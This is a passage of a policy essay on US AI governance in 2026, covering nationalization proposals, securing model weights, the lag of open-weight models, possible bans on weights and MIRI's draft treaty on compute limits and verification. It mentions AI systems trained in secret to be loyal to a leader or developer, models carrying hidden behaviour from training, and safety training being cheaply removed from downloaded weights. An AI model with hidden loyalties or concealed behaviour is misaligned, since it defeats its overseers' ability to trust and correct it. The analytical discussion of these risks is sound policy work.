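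The journalist Spencer Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, wants the state to take over the AI companies. He calls AI a weapon of mass destruction controlled by a few untrustworthy men. He cites an Anthropic researcher who puts the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10 per cent, and notes that outsiders can't tell whether the companies are building an "extinction machine" or committing fraud. He also says Anthropic's draft bill would allow a model to kill or seriously injure up to 50 people. That is unfair, because the bill sets a threshold for when regulators may block a model and does not permit harm below that threshold.

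Some readers thought the column proposed bailing out the industry. Ackerman (2026) replied in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* that the owners should receive nothing, and named the Defense Production Act as the means of confiscation.

The Defense Production Act is probably too weak to nationalize an AI developer. It lets the government put its orders first, but the original power to requisition property lapsed in 1953. In 1952, Truman seized the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War, and the Supreme Court ordered him to return them because Congress had not authorized the seizure. The Constitution also requires fair compensation when the government takes private property, and Congress paid the previous owners even when it nationalized fissile material in 1946. Investors valued Anthropic at $380 billion in February 2026, before most of its recent growth, so a lawful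 purchase of even one leading developer would be extremely expensive.

If Congress nationalized Anthropic, it would also have to decide whether to keep selling writing help and software tools to the public or cut off the businesses that rely on them. The Atomic Energy Commission didn't face this choice with bombs, because it made them for only one buyer.

### The Manhattan Project was smaller

The Manhattan Project cost about $2 billion by the end of 1945, or roughly $35 billion in today's money. Anthropic's securities filing disclosed about 25 times as much in future spending commitments, about $895 billion, mostly for computing and infrastructure.

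Adjusting only for inflation understates the scale of the Manhattan Project, because the US economy was much smaller then. At its peak, the project took about 0.4 per cent of the country's annual output, which would be around $125 billion a year now. Anthropic's commitments would come to about the same amount per year if spread over seven years. By this fairer comparison, Anthropic, one of several competing AI companies, plans to spend on the scale of the Manhattan Project.

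The Manhattan Project, however, had a much larger staff than either Anthropic or OpenAI. It employed about 130,000 people at its peak in 1944, equivalent to more than 300,000 today after adjusting for population growth, while the two companies each employ several thousand. Most of the wartime workers built and ran the plants, whereas AI companies pay other firms for the equivalent work of making chips, building data centres and generating power.

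A government that took over Anthropic would therefore get a fairly small staff, some extremely valuable files and huge spending commitments. If it broke those commitments, suppliers that had borrowed to build the data centres could fail.

### Guarding the weights from a foreign state

People who want government control often argue that private companies can't protect their models from foreign spies. The most detailed study of the problem is *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Sella Nevo and colleagues at RAND, a research organization that has long advised the American military. They identified 38 ways to steal a model's weights and defined five security levels, each based on the kinds of attackers a developer could probably stop.

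Level 1 should stop amateurs, and level 2 should stop professional hackers who make a modest effort. Level 3 should stop criminal gangs and dishonest employees. Level 4 should withstand routine operations by the most capable intelligence services. Level 5 should withstand their top-priority operations, which might involve a thousand specialists, several years and a budget of up to $1 billion.

To reach the highest security levels, a company would have to change how it works. It would keep the weights in a few guarded places, on networks cut off from the internet, and give very few people access to them. No one person could copy or change them. The company would investigate its staff, monitor them for signs of bribery or blackmail, and check that nobody had tampered with its hardware before delivery.

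One useful measure against theft is to limit how fast data can leave the building. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte. A thief could copy it in about 13 minutes over a connection of ten gigabits a second. At one megabyte a second, it would take more than 11 days, which gives the guards a chance to notice. The slower connection could still carry well over 100,000 words of answers a second, because text takes up so little space.

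Complete isolation from the internet would be fine for a model that only a few thousand researchers use, but it would end the business of a company that serves hundreds of millions of people. Such a company needs far more capacity and keeps copies of its weights in many data centres, some owned by other companies. Nevo and colleagues thought level 5 would take at least five years to reach and would require help from the government's security agencies.

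No leading AI developer is publicly known to have reached security level 5, and companies have been a long way from it. In 2022 and 2023 a Google engineer, Linwei Ding, copied more than a thousand files on the company's AI chips and data centres by pasting their contents into a notes program on his work laptop. He also had a colleague scan his badge at the office while he was in China. A jury convicted him in January 2026. Anthropic tightened its security in May 2025 with more than 100 measures, including limits on outgoing data, but said the new standard did not cover sophisticated insiders or state hackers who specifically targeted the company.

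Vetting would be awkward even with a small staff. A 2023 survey by the think tank MacroPolo found that 38 per cent of top AI researchers at American institutions had taken their first degree in China, slightly more than in the United States. FBI checks like the Atomic Energy Commission's could drive many of them away. But the checks would directly affect thousands of employees, whereas the Commission's covered around 100,000, so vetting for AI might intrude on fewer people than vetting for the bomb did.

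The rules would also have to work better than they did in the 1940s. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, passed his vetting and gave the Soviet Union the design of the plutonium bomb. Soviet engineers still needed years to make the plutonium, but someone who steals a model's weights has the finished product and needs only enough chips to run it.

State ownership would not guarantee this security. In 2017 a group called the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools obtained from the NSA, and within weeks other attackers used one of them in an attack that disrupted British hospitals. The NSA had clearances, guards and secret networks, but its tools were software and someone still managed to copy them. Government help would probably improve the companies' security a great deal, but they could get most of that help without being nationalized.

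### A weapon or an industrial revolution

In March 2026, the technology analyst Ben Thompson made the strongest argument for the Pentagon's side based on the nuclear comparison. He wrote that if a private company had invented nuclear weapons and tried to dictate terms to the military, the United States would have every reason to destroy the company. On this view, Amodei could not reasonably compare chips to nuclear weapons and then expect the state to treat Anthropic as an ordinary supplier.

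The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who joined a brief supporting Anthropic, replied in an essay that month that AI is more like industrialization than a weapon. A nuclear bomb does one thing, while industrialization changed almost every kind of work and also produced tanks, bombers and poison gas. Free countries restricted particular weapons and dangerous activities without deciding that the state should own every factory or tell each one what to make. Patel would do the same with AI by banning specific harmful uses, such as cyberattacks.

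Comparing AI to industry describes its economics well but is less reassuring about its dangers. A car factory needs months of retooling before it can make tanks, and people nearby will notice, whereas a model that writes accounting software can write a cyberattack program the same day. Industrial countries also accepted a great deal of state control in emergencies. In February 1942, American officials stopped civilian car production and turned the factories over to war work, although the companies kept their property and got their markets back afterwards.

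Patel also argues that AI could make mass surveillance affordable for governments. He estimated the cost of having a model watch every security camera in the United States. If there are 100 million cameras and the model examines one image from each every ten seconds, it will process about 3 million images per camera a year. At 1,000 tokens (the small units in which models process data) per image and ten cents per million tokens, this would cost about $30 billion a year. If the price falls tenfold each year, as Patel expects, the annual cost will be $300 million two years later. Most governments could easily afford that, so the main obstacle would be the law or a supplier's refusal.

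Governments have always needed many people's help to oppress others. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson and colleagues at the research organization Forethought argue that the ability of soldiers and officials to refuse illegal orders has protected democracies. A leader whose AI systems could replace them and obeyed only him would not need their consent. A single government project would make such a coup more likely, because no competing developer would have equally capable systems to detect or resist it.

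### Leaving it to the executives

Private ownership also concentrates power. Ackerman reasonably asks why a handful of executives should control something they themselves describe as potentially lethal to everyone. Voters can remove a president, but they have no say over who runs OpenAI. Its board dismissed Altman in November 2023 for being "not consistently candid", but within five days he had returned and most of the board members were leaving. Davidson and colleagues worry about company leaders as well as heads of state, since a developer could secretly train its models to be loyal to itself. Even Amodei, in a January 2026 essay, listed AI companies among those who might misuse the power of AI.

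Still, several competing companies are probably safer than a single owner of any kind, and a company has no police or army. Nationalization would give the government, which has both, control of the most capable models too. That risk would be worth taking only if the alternative were much worse, for example if competition between the companies were about to cause a catastrophe that a single project could avoid. Ackerman believes competition might do this. But an official racing China could be just as reckless as a company racing its competitors, and the commission wanted its project specifically for that race.

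The dispute over Claude could have been much smaller if Congress had decided how far the government may use AI to watch Americans and when a weapon may choose its own targets. A supplier could then agree to "all lawful uses" without giving up much, and its competitors would face the same limits. Congress would also need a way to check that the military obeyed those limits, because most of this work is secret. Anthropic could not see what the Pentagon did with Claude, so even a contract that kept both restrictions would have depended on officials following it.

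## Models anyone can download

In June 2026 a single letter from officials could cut every foreigner off from Fable because Anthropic ran the model on servers it controlled. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, nobody can cut off access that way. Several companies, most of them Chinese, publish models that trail the best closed ones by only a few months. So the government can keep a dangerous ability from spreading by controlling a few American companies, but only until an open-weight model has it too.

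### No recall

A developer usually publishes a model's weights by uploading them to a hosting site such as Hugging Face. People in many countries download copies within hours, and some of them compress or retrain the model and upload it under another name. Deleting the original does not remove these copies, so nobody can recall an open-weight model, even if the developer and its government both want to.

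A downloaded model also loses most of its safeguards. Filters and monitoring run on the developer's servers, so the model keeps only its training to refuse dangerous requests, which its new owner can undo. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House's committee on China, puts the cost of undoing it at a few thousand dollars of compute. Some models refuse little to begin with. GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, refused none of the hacking tasks and biology tasks with possible harmful uses that the nonprofit SaferAI gave it, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

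Someone who steals a nuclear weapon or its design gains much less than someone who copies an AI model. A warhead thief can't copy the warhead and may not get past the coded locks on many American weapons. The owner can also discover the theft by counting the remaining warheads. Someone who steals a design still has to make the fissile material. Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, took centrifuge designs home from the Netherlands in 1975, and Pakistan needed most of a decade to make bomb-grade uranium with them.

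Khan's network later sold centrifuges to Libya. After Libya gave up its weapons programme in 2003, American officials flew the parts to Oak Ridge. The network's computer files were harder to deal with. The Swiss government destroyed bomb designs it had found on the computers of Swiss engineers who had worked with Khan, but it could not be sure these were the only copies. Anyone with another copy would still need uranium or plutonium to build a bomb.

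### How far behind the open models are

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured each open-weight model's lag as the number of days since a publicly available closed model first reached the same score on an index of many tests. On 3 December the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Kimi was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November, and the lag grows by a day every day until someone publishes a better open-weight model. An average is a useful check because the lag changes daily, and Edwards and Emberson (2026) calculated one for the first five months of 2026 in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*.

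Ergo has caught up with Claude Fable 5, the model that Lutnick barred foreigners from using in June. Kimi K3.1 Pro scores higher than Fable 5, so anyone in the world could download a model that was better overall by 4 November at the latest, less than five months after Lutnick's letter. But an overall score is weak evidence of skill at hacking, the ability that worried officials.

Open-weight models are further behind in cybersecurity. In October, Lee and Barry (2026) estimated a lag of six to seven months by comparing scores on hacking and security tests (*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*). Z.ai's GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model, scored 160, between OpenAI's GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162). The best closed models scored 171 (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Some of the scores are rough because they come from only a few tests. *How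 Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, found a lag of four to seven months for slightly older models, down from six to ten months through most of 2025.

The two House committees argue that developers can no longer assume a safe six-month lead in cybersecurity. They cite an American developer's finding that Z.ai's newest model could build complete attack programs about as well as Anthropic's Mythos Preview, only five months after Anthropic had considered its own model too dangerous for general release. Mythos Preview scores 165 on the scale that Lee and Barry used, still a little ahead of GLM-5.3, so the committees may be exaggerating slightly, but a difference of a month or two hardly affects their argument.

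Most of these figures may understate the real lag, because developers can tune their models to well-known tests. An earlier comparison, *How far behind are open models?*, used 17 sets of tests. Open-weight models were four to six months behind on tests with public questions, but eight to ten months behind on tests with private ones. Raschka also notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with models they hadn't released.

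### What a few months are worth

Suppose a closed American model is the first to have a dangerous ability. Officials can ask its developer to delay the release, choose the first users or filter the model's answers. These measures keep the ability from most people until an open-weight model has it too. At the current lag, that gives society about three to seven months after the closed model's release, plus up to 30 days if the government and its trusted partners had early access.

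A bank may be able to repair the flaws that such a model finds in its software within a few months, but replacing weak encryption throughout an economy takes much longer. Britain, for example, has given its most important systems until 2030. According to The Decoder, AISI warns that the shrinking lag leaves defenders less time to prepare for new kinds of attack.

The government can't gain time just by slowing down American companies, because foreign developers would keep working. If no company had released a better closed model than Fable 5.1, Moonshot would have erased the American lead in 64 days. However, some open-weight developers learn from closed models through distillation, and the House committees say that major Chinese developers used fake accounts to distill American models. If American companies kept their best models to themselves, these developers would have less to copy and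 might also slow down. Nobody knows by how much, and withholding the models would be expensive for companies that depend on selling access.

### From a server to a gaming computer

The largest open-weight models don't run on ordinary computers. Ergo has about 1.1 trillion weights. Compressed to half a byte each, they take up 550 gigabytes, which fits in the memory of one server with eight H100 chips. A small company can rent such a server by the hour. The November export rule starts to apply at about 100 times as many chips.

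Smaller models can run on a home computer. In August 2025 the research group Epoch AI estimated that the best models that fit on a single high-end gaming card, the Nvidia RTX 5090, matched the most capable models of six to twelve months earlier. The card cost less than $2,500. Epoch AI warned that developers are more likely to tune small models to particular tests, so the lag in everyday use may be somewhat longer.

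In AI Engineer's *The Desktop Frontier* (2026), Ahmad Osman, a conference speaker, more cautiously predicts that a model as good as GLM-5.2 will run on one such gaming card by late 2027, about 18 months after his talk. GLM-5.2 was itself four to seven months behind the closed frontier in cybersecurity, so frontier capability in that field would take about two years to reach a gaming card. Osman calls his forecast conservative. Even if he is right about the date, two years is a short time to prepare for millions of people having an ability that a few companies now guard. Training also requires less compute over time, which makes matters worse because more developers can produce such models.

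### American companies, Chinese models

Many American businesses already depend on open-weight models from China. The House committees published their report on this on 20 November after a seven-month investigation, and IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) gives some of the figures. Airbnb uses customized versions of Alibaba's Qwen models to help with about 80,000 exchanges a day between guests, hosts and its AI assistant, and to summarize roughly 250,000 support cases and calls. DoorDash had deployed 25 families of Chinese models that each cost at least $5,000 to run. It estimated that replacing one of them, which is part of a larger system, could take six months.

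Neither company had paid a Chinese developer or signed a contract with one. Airbnb runs its models on servers in the United States, and the committees accept that this greatly reduces the risk of sending customers' data to China. But it also means officials can't find out who uses Chinese AI by looking at imports or payments. A uranium mill in 1950 needed a licence for each sale of ore, whereas DoorDash's engineers only had to download a file.

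The committees compare this to Huawei and ZTE, Chinese companies whose cheap equipment spread through American telephone networks until Congress set up a $5 billion programme to remove it. They think AI will be harder to remove, because a business can adapt and rename a model and build it into other products without saying where it came from. Their argument is convincing about the difficulty of removal but less so about the danger, since a Qwen model on an American server can't send data back to its maker the way a compromised router might. The model could still contain hidden behaviour from its training.

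The report's 12 recommendations include an American programme to build open-weight models, a standard for recording where models come from, and an "AI bill of materials" that lists the models inside a product (Smalley, *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, 2026). The committees also recommend barring Chinese models from federal contract work and from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure. In September, Congress advanced a separate bill that would promote American open-weight models and publicize the risks of Chinese ones (The Star, *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race*, 2026).

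These proposals deal mainly with dependence on China. They would do little about misuse, because rules for federal contractors wouldn't stop a criminal from using a Chinese model to attack a bank. The committees mention an attacker who breached several South Korean financial institutions in the autumn with a tool that ran on a DeepSeek model.

### The exemption from the White House review

Parts of the secret review framework leaked after the White House showed it to AI companies on 4 August. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reported the next day that the framework exempted open-weight models. Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026) cites unnamed people as saying that the framework called for tests only of closed American models with the most advanced cyber abilities. Exempt models might still face a review later if they made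 a breakthrough.

If a review finds a problem in a closed model after its release, the company can fix or withdraw it. With an open-weight model, the government's only chance to address a problem is before release.

The exemption makes more sense while open-weight models lag behind closed ones. Officials will usually have tested a closed model with similar abilities months earlier, and a delay would hurt American developers who are trying to win customers back from Chinese ones. When Amazon published Ergo, it matched an overall score that Fable 5 had reached 175 days earlier, so officials would probably have learned little from a review. But this reasoning fails for the first open-weight model that reaches the frontier, and nobody will know which one that is without testing it. A short test for any model above a certain score would cover that case with little burden on developers, though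 it would still miss foreign models.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the United States could sanction foreign models that copied American ones, and suggested putting pressure on companies that use Chinese AI (quoted in OODA Loop's *China’s ‘AI for All’ Offensive Defies US Containment Playbook*). Officials in Washington debated banning open weights outright in the summer but decided against it, according to *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), a report by Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser.

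### Where a ban would have to work

A ban would need new legal authority. The Jamestown Foundation, which studies China, writes that Washington has no legal tool for controlling weights. Even the Diffusion Rule did not restrict published models. If Congress outlawed publishing or using certain open-weight models, officials could enforce the law against publishers, hosting sites, cloud providers, businesses or people with a copy at home.

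Publishers are the easiest to deal with. Few companies can train a model near the frontier, and a licence requirement would directly affect only them. The injunction against *The Progressive* and the export licences for encryption code are Cold War precedents, though both ended badly for the government. Mark and Scher expect courts to protect weights less than research, so officials might do better this time. But most of the leading publishers are in China. Z.ai published GLM-5.3 while on the Commerce Department's Entity List, which restricts American exports to named companies. Washington would have to bargain with Beijing, much as it pressed France in the 1970s to drop sales of reprocessing plants to South Korea and Pakistan. Beijing has reportedly considered limiting foreign access to its most advanced models for its own reasons, so an agreement may be possible.

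Officials could next order American hosting sites to remove a banned model. A site can recognize an exact copy by its digital fingerprint, a short code calculated from the file. But the fingerprint changes if anyone alters a single weight, so to find altered copies the site would need to compare weights or test how each uploaded model behaves. Users could also download the model from a foreign site unless the government filtered internet traffic. The nearest Cold War precedent is a 1962 law that made the Post Office hold foreign communist propaganda until the addressee asked for it. The Supreme Court struck it down three years later. Congress has since exempted "informational materials" from some of the president's sanctions powers, but no court has decided whether the exemption covers model weights.

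Cloud providers don't normally look at what customers run on the chips they rent. To enforce a ban, they would have to inspect customers' files, or make customers declare their models and then check the declarations. The November rule on chips already pushes foreign data centres some way in this direction. The Cold War precedent was much smaller. In the late 1980s, the United States sold India a Cray supercomputer for weather forecasting on condition that nobody used it for weapons work, and officials had only that one machine to watch. A cloud company has a huge number of customers, any of whom could run Ergo on one server.

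For businesses, the government could start by barring its own contractors from using Chinese models in federal work. This has a solid precedent, since the Atomic Energy Commission put security rules in its contracts. Extending the ban to every company would be much harder. The Commission tracked fissile material by weight and could investigate if a kilogram was missing. An inspector at a delivery company would have to find one file among millions, possibly renamed and with altered parameters, or a model inside software bought from a supplier. A list of the software's components would help if the supplier was honest.

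To enforce a ban on model weights, police would need to search people's computers, or software companies would have to scan them. Nuclear control never required this, because ordinary people didn't have plutonium at home. Americans could lawfully use PGP even while federal investigators pursued Zimmermann over its export. Laws against images of child sexual abuse do make it a crime to possess a file, and they have broad public support. They let police punish people who have the images, but they haven't eliminated them. A ban on weights would have to work much better than that to prevent a catastrophe, and it would have far less support, since most people who download a model want help with programming or homework.

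A law that covered only publishers, large hosting sites and federal contractors would apply to perhaps a few thousand organizations and would be quite manageable. It would slow commercial adoption but do almost nothing to stop a determined criminal or a foreign intelligence service, since either would need only one surviving copy of the model.

### Withhold the weights or publish them

People who want developers to withhold powerful weights can appeal to nuclear history. States guard fissile material because it is the ingredient would-be bomb-makers lack, and weights are the equivalent for people who can't train a frontier model. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April, it warned that the spread of such abilities beyond responsible users could have severe consequences. The podcaster Rob Wiblin said it would be a disaster if criminals or hostile states got hold of the model.

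The researcher Nathan Lambert collected these statements because he thought they were exaggerated. Earlier in October, he had argued that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Mythos had leaked in April, since GLM-5.3 had roughly the same abilities and little had changed in the month after its release. Then a wave of critical software flaws became public within days, which people called "Black October". In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) largely stands by his view but admits he is nervous about it, and concedes that "fine" may be the wrong word for the expensive work ahead. He also notes that finding a flaw is only one step in an attack.

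That step is getting cheap. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Ament, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) found that GLM-5.3 could turn published security fixes into working attacks, for around $1,000 each, before users received the update.

Attackers already use open-weight models. According to the House Homeland Security Committee, the South Korean breaches hit several of the country's largest banks within days. But Lambert notes that the chaos has so far affected only people who run large digital products, and he takes reports of overstretched emergency responders as a sign that the system is working. He accepts that this could change. The best open-weight models are still about half a year behind the frontier in hacking.

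Defenders of openness also point to how people use the models. Mozilla's examples include a broadcaster in New Zealand that builds speech models for the Māori language, and East African farmers who diagnose diseased cassava leaves with a model that runs on a phone without a signal. In September, Mozilla put the best open-weight model three points behind the leading closed model on a general index, at 60 per cent of the price. Researchers outside the big companies can study how a model works only if they have its weights. A hospital can use an open-weight model to look for flaws in its own systems without sending its code to anyone. Since June 2026, foreign customers have had another reason to prefer such models, because Washington cannot shut them off by sending a letter.

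Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, thinks the debate over restricting access is already over for hacking. He agrees with the cybersecurity agencies of the United States and four allies, which urged organizations in June to prepare because governments can no longer limit these abilities to well-meaning users. He is probably right about hacking, because defenders can use the same models and send a software fix to millions of computers overnight. But his conclusion doesn't extend to biology. If an open-weight model could guide someone through making a dangerous pathogen, there would be no equally fast fix, since a vaccine would take months to make and distribute.

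This difference is a reason to base decisions about releasing weights on what each model can do, rather than to treat all weights alike. Publishing a model can't be undone, while a developer that withholds one can still publish it a year later. An American developer with a model that might help make a pathogen should therefore wait, and a law could reasonably require it to. How much that achieves depends on whether the next company to build such a model, which may be in Beijing, also waits.

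## A draft treaty to halt superintelligence

An agreement between the United States and China could make waiting safer for both, because neither would have to fear that the other was using the time to catch up. The most detailed proposal is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI, a nonprofit, thinks that building superintelligence with present methods would most likely end in catastrophe.

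The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues has fifteen articles and would stop the development of superintelligence until people know how to build it safely, possibly for decades. The United States and China would start as the only members of a governing council, each with a veto, and a technical body would handle daily work. Scher and colleagues concede that neither government is worried enough to sign. MIRI's *Summary* (May 2026) keeps all the original limits.

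### How much training

The draft limits training computation because nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it. Anyone could train a new model with up to 10^22 operations without approval. Between 10^22 and 10^24, a developer would have to show the technical body its code and data, use only techniques on an approved list, and get written permission from an American inspector and a Chinese inspector on site. Training above 10^24 would be illegal, though the technical body could make exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars.

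The draft sets a separate limit for existing models, forbidding more than 10^23 operations of further training on any of them. It doesn't try to collect the many models that developers had already trained with more than 10^24 operations, some of which anyone can download.

MIRI's draft treaty would ban training runs above 10^24 operations, about a third of what DeepSeek used to train V3 in 2024. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares the draft with three other proposals that set a ceiling. One sets it at 10^25 and two at 10^27, a thousand times higher than MIRI's. Scher and colleagues chose a low figure for the draft to leave a margin for better algorithms, and because setting it too high could be disastrous.

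### What a university could own

To enforce these limits, governments would have to know where the chips are. The draft requires monitoring of any group of AI chips with more computing power or memory than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. MIRI likens this to the cluster of a well-funded university laboratory. A small firm could keep two standard eight-chip H100 servers without monitoring, but a third in the same building would put it over the threshold. A single server with eight of Nvidia's newer B200 chips also exceeds it. The American export rule of November 2026 starts at about 760 H100s and applies only to computing for certain foreign companies.

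Under the draft treaty, large data centres could stay where they are and remain privately owned if they let monitors in. Owners of clusters smaller than about 1,000 H100s would generally have to move their chips to a shared facility and use them over the internet. Scher and colleagues don't consider this very burdensome, since cloud customers already work this way. This would be harder for a hospital that keeps its own servers so that patients' records never leave the building.

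The treaty text gives countries 120 days to find, register and consolidate every covered cluster. According to an appendix, this is expected to take two years for clusters of 16 to 100 chips, which is a more plausible timeline.

Sixteen H100s would need about a week to perform 10^22 operations and two years to perform 10^24, so an unmonitored cluster of that size is too slow to be much use for illegally training a new model. But it could reach the 10^23 limit for retraining existing models in about ten weeks, so someone could download a powerful model and illegally retrain it on unmonitored chips.

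### Counting kilograms and counting chips

Scher and colleagues borrow heavily from nuclear inspections. In 2024 the IAEA carried out more than 3,000 field checks at over 1,300 nuclear facilities and other locations. It has fewer than 300 inspectors, about 1,400 cameras, more than 23,000 seals and a safeguards budget of roughly €160 million a year. The agency counts nuclear material in "significant quantities", each about enough for one bomb, and aims to detect the diversion of one such quantity of highly enriched uranium within a month, according to an IAEA (2025) report on Iran.

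Chips are easier to count than nuclear material because each one is either present or missing. Plutonium in a reprocessing plant sticks to pipes and ends up in waste, and small measurement errors add up. In 2003 Japan acknowledged that its Tokai plant could not account for 206 kilograms, enough for about 25 bombs by the IAEA's measure, though later analysis explained most of the gap. New chips also come from only a few factories, so Koopmanschap and Barten think inspectors could follow each one from production to installation. If inspectors have doubts about a data centre, they can have its power cut off.

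It is harder to find out what the chips are doing. Uranium has to be moved or enriched before anyone can make a bomb from it, whereas an operator can break the rules without moving a chip. Inspectors would compare the operator's account of its work with the power use and network traffic they measured, and rerun some of the work to see whether the results matched. They could also slow the connections between chips. This would hinder training more than answering users' questions, which needs much less traffic, because chips that train a large model together have to exchange updates constantly. *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* describes a prototype of such a limit that withstood basic attempts at cheating, including the use of a training method designed for slow connections.

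*Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training* is more pessimistic, finding that training "would hardly slow at all" without reliable proof of what chips and their memory are doing, frequent memory wipes, and highly accurate recomputation of results. All three still need development. The draft treaty would require operators to switch off any chips that inspectors couldn't verify, so if these methods failed, ordinary users would lose AI services they already had.

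The draft would also need many more inspectors than the IAEA has, because it calls for continuous on-site checks. Suppose governments put the chips in 500 facilities and kept one American and one Chinese inspector on duty at each, day and night. Filling each post around the clock takes about five people, so they would need about 5,000 inspectors. At $200,000 each per year, the inspectors would cost about $1 billion a year, a tiny fraction of what Anthropic alone has committed to spend.

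Access is a much bigger obstacle than money. According to Nuclear Engineering International, the IAEA has access to only selected facilities in the five recognized nuclear-weapon states. These include the United States and China, which most need to inspect each other under the draft but have never opened all their nuclear plants to the agency. The START treaty, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1991, is a better precedent. American and Russian inspectors carried out hundreds of on-site inspections in the first few years after it took effect in 1994.

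### Proving that nothing is hidden

Inspectors also have to show that there are no secret data centres. Daley (2026) describes a nuclear version of this problem in *Proving the Negative*. In early 1963, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year to police a complete ban on nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. Seismographs could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, so each number was a political judgement about how much doubt a government could accept. The treaty the two countries signed that year did not ban underground tests.

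Nuclear inspectors can look for physical traces, but AI chips leave no telltale dust in a room that once held them. The IAEA found man-made uranium particles at three undeclared sites in Iran that it visited in 2019 and 2020. Even so, at the end of 2024 the agency was still checking for undeclared material in 61 states and could confirm only that their declared material remained in peaceful use, Energy Jobline (2025) reported.

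The table combines Scher and colleagues' estimates of how quickly a hidden cluster could reach the threshold above which new training is banned with Koopmanschap and Barten's account of what might reveal the cluster.

| H100s | Time to reach 10^24 operations | Visible signs |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 28 hours | Large cooling plant, 10 megawatts of power |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Chillers like those on hospitals and hotels |
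| 100 | 117 days | Fits in a 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning |
| 16 | 2 years | None to speak of |

Satellites can reliably find sites with about 10,000 H100s or more, but a hundred chips would be enough to break the rule in four months. Koopmanschap and Barten add that a government trying to hide a site might conceal even 10,000 to 100,000 chips. They estimate that investigators tracing the world's 20 million AI chips to their owners could fail to account for about a million.

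One illegal run of 10^24 operations would not produce superintelligence with current methods, so a few hidden containers would not be a catastrophe. A large secret site would be much more dangerous. A country that suspected one could request a challenge inspection, and the host would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours. The draft allows up to 20 challenge inspections a year in each country. But it has a serious flaw, because the governing council must agree unanimously, so either the United States or China could veto an inspection of its own territory. Scher and colleagues modelled this procedure on the Chemical Weapons Convention, where an inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the council vote to stop it.

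A future version could drop the veto, but the two governments might insist on it because of the problem Daley mainly warns about. Inspections that reassure a rival can also reveal secrets it could use in a crisis, while limiting what inspectors see leaves more doubt about cheating. Daley also points out that verification can't create a shared interest in restraint. A country that expects a lasting advantage from reaching superintelligence first has little reason to accept monitoring. He examines a more modest agreement, in which both countries declare large training runs in advance but can still carry them out. Scher and colleagues would start with similar declarations and work up to a ban.

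Insiders could report violations that satellites miss. The draft would protect employees, contractors, suppliers and researchers who did so, along with their families. It would cancel any secrecy agreement that prevented them from reporting, let them report anonymously, and require member countries to offer them asylum. The IAEA's rules contain no such protections. Whistleblowers would be most useful against big secret projects, which need builders, technicians and suppliers. They would help less with a container run by five loyal people, and asylum would do little for an engineer who can't leave the country.

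### Restricting research

The draft also restricts research that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train. The restrictions cover methods of training across scattered sites, better AI chips and improvements in how chips are made. The technical body would decide which work to ban and which to allow under supervision. Member countries could not assist banned research in any way, including by teaching or publishing it. In the United States, this would conflict with constitutional limits on prior restraint.

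Scher and colleagues say that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but the limits on chips would fail without it. They assume that the compute needed for a given ability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, work that takes 16 chips today, the treaty's limit, would take about five chips after one year, two after two years, and less than one after three. Governments would eventually have to monitor home computers, which Scher and colleagues doubt is possible and consider morally undesirable. They would rather have governments monitor a small number of researchers than everyone who owns a computer.

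The paper proposing the treaty estimates that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff and that about 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences. Under the treaty, inspectors would interview some researchers, track where they work, and place auditors in organizations that might be doing restricted work. A similar number of Americans, about 100,000, needed clearance for nuclear work during the Cold War. But those workers had chosen secret jobs, while many AI researchers teach students and publish in open journals.

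The draft allows research on particular applications, such as drug discovery, as long as it doesn't advance general abilities. This boundary would be very hard to draw. Google researchers introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in a 2017 paper mainly about machine translation. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer cut the compute needed to reach a given level of performance by a factor of seven, equivalent to about two years of normal progress. An official reading the paper in 2017 could easily have classed it as harmless work on translation.

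### Two governments in charge

Scher and colleagues defend these measures mainly by pointing to the risk of going without them. They write that many experts put the chance that AI causes human extinction at around 10 per cent, and argue that no government would accept such a risk elsewhere. In a 2023 survey they cite, 38 per cent of researchers who had published at leading AI conferences gave at least a 10 per cent chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction. They also stress that people could keep using existing AI, including chatbots and specialized tools.

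This resembles Judge Warren's reasoning in the *Progressive* case, except that Scher and colleagues give a probability. But a 10 per cent risk justifies the treaty only if the treaty would greatly reduce that risk without creating others nearly as bad. The treaty would also postpone the medical and scientific benefits of better general models, perhaps for decades.

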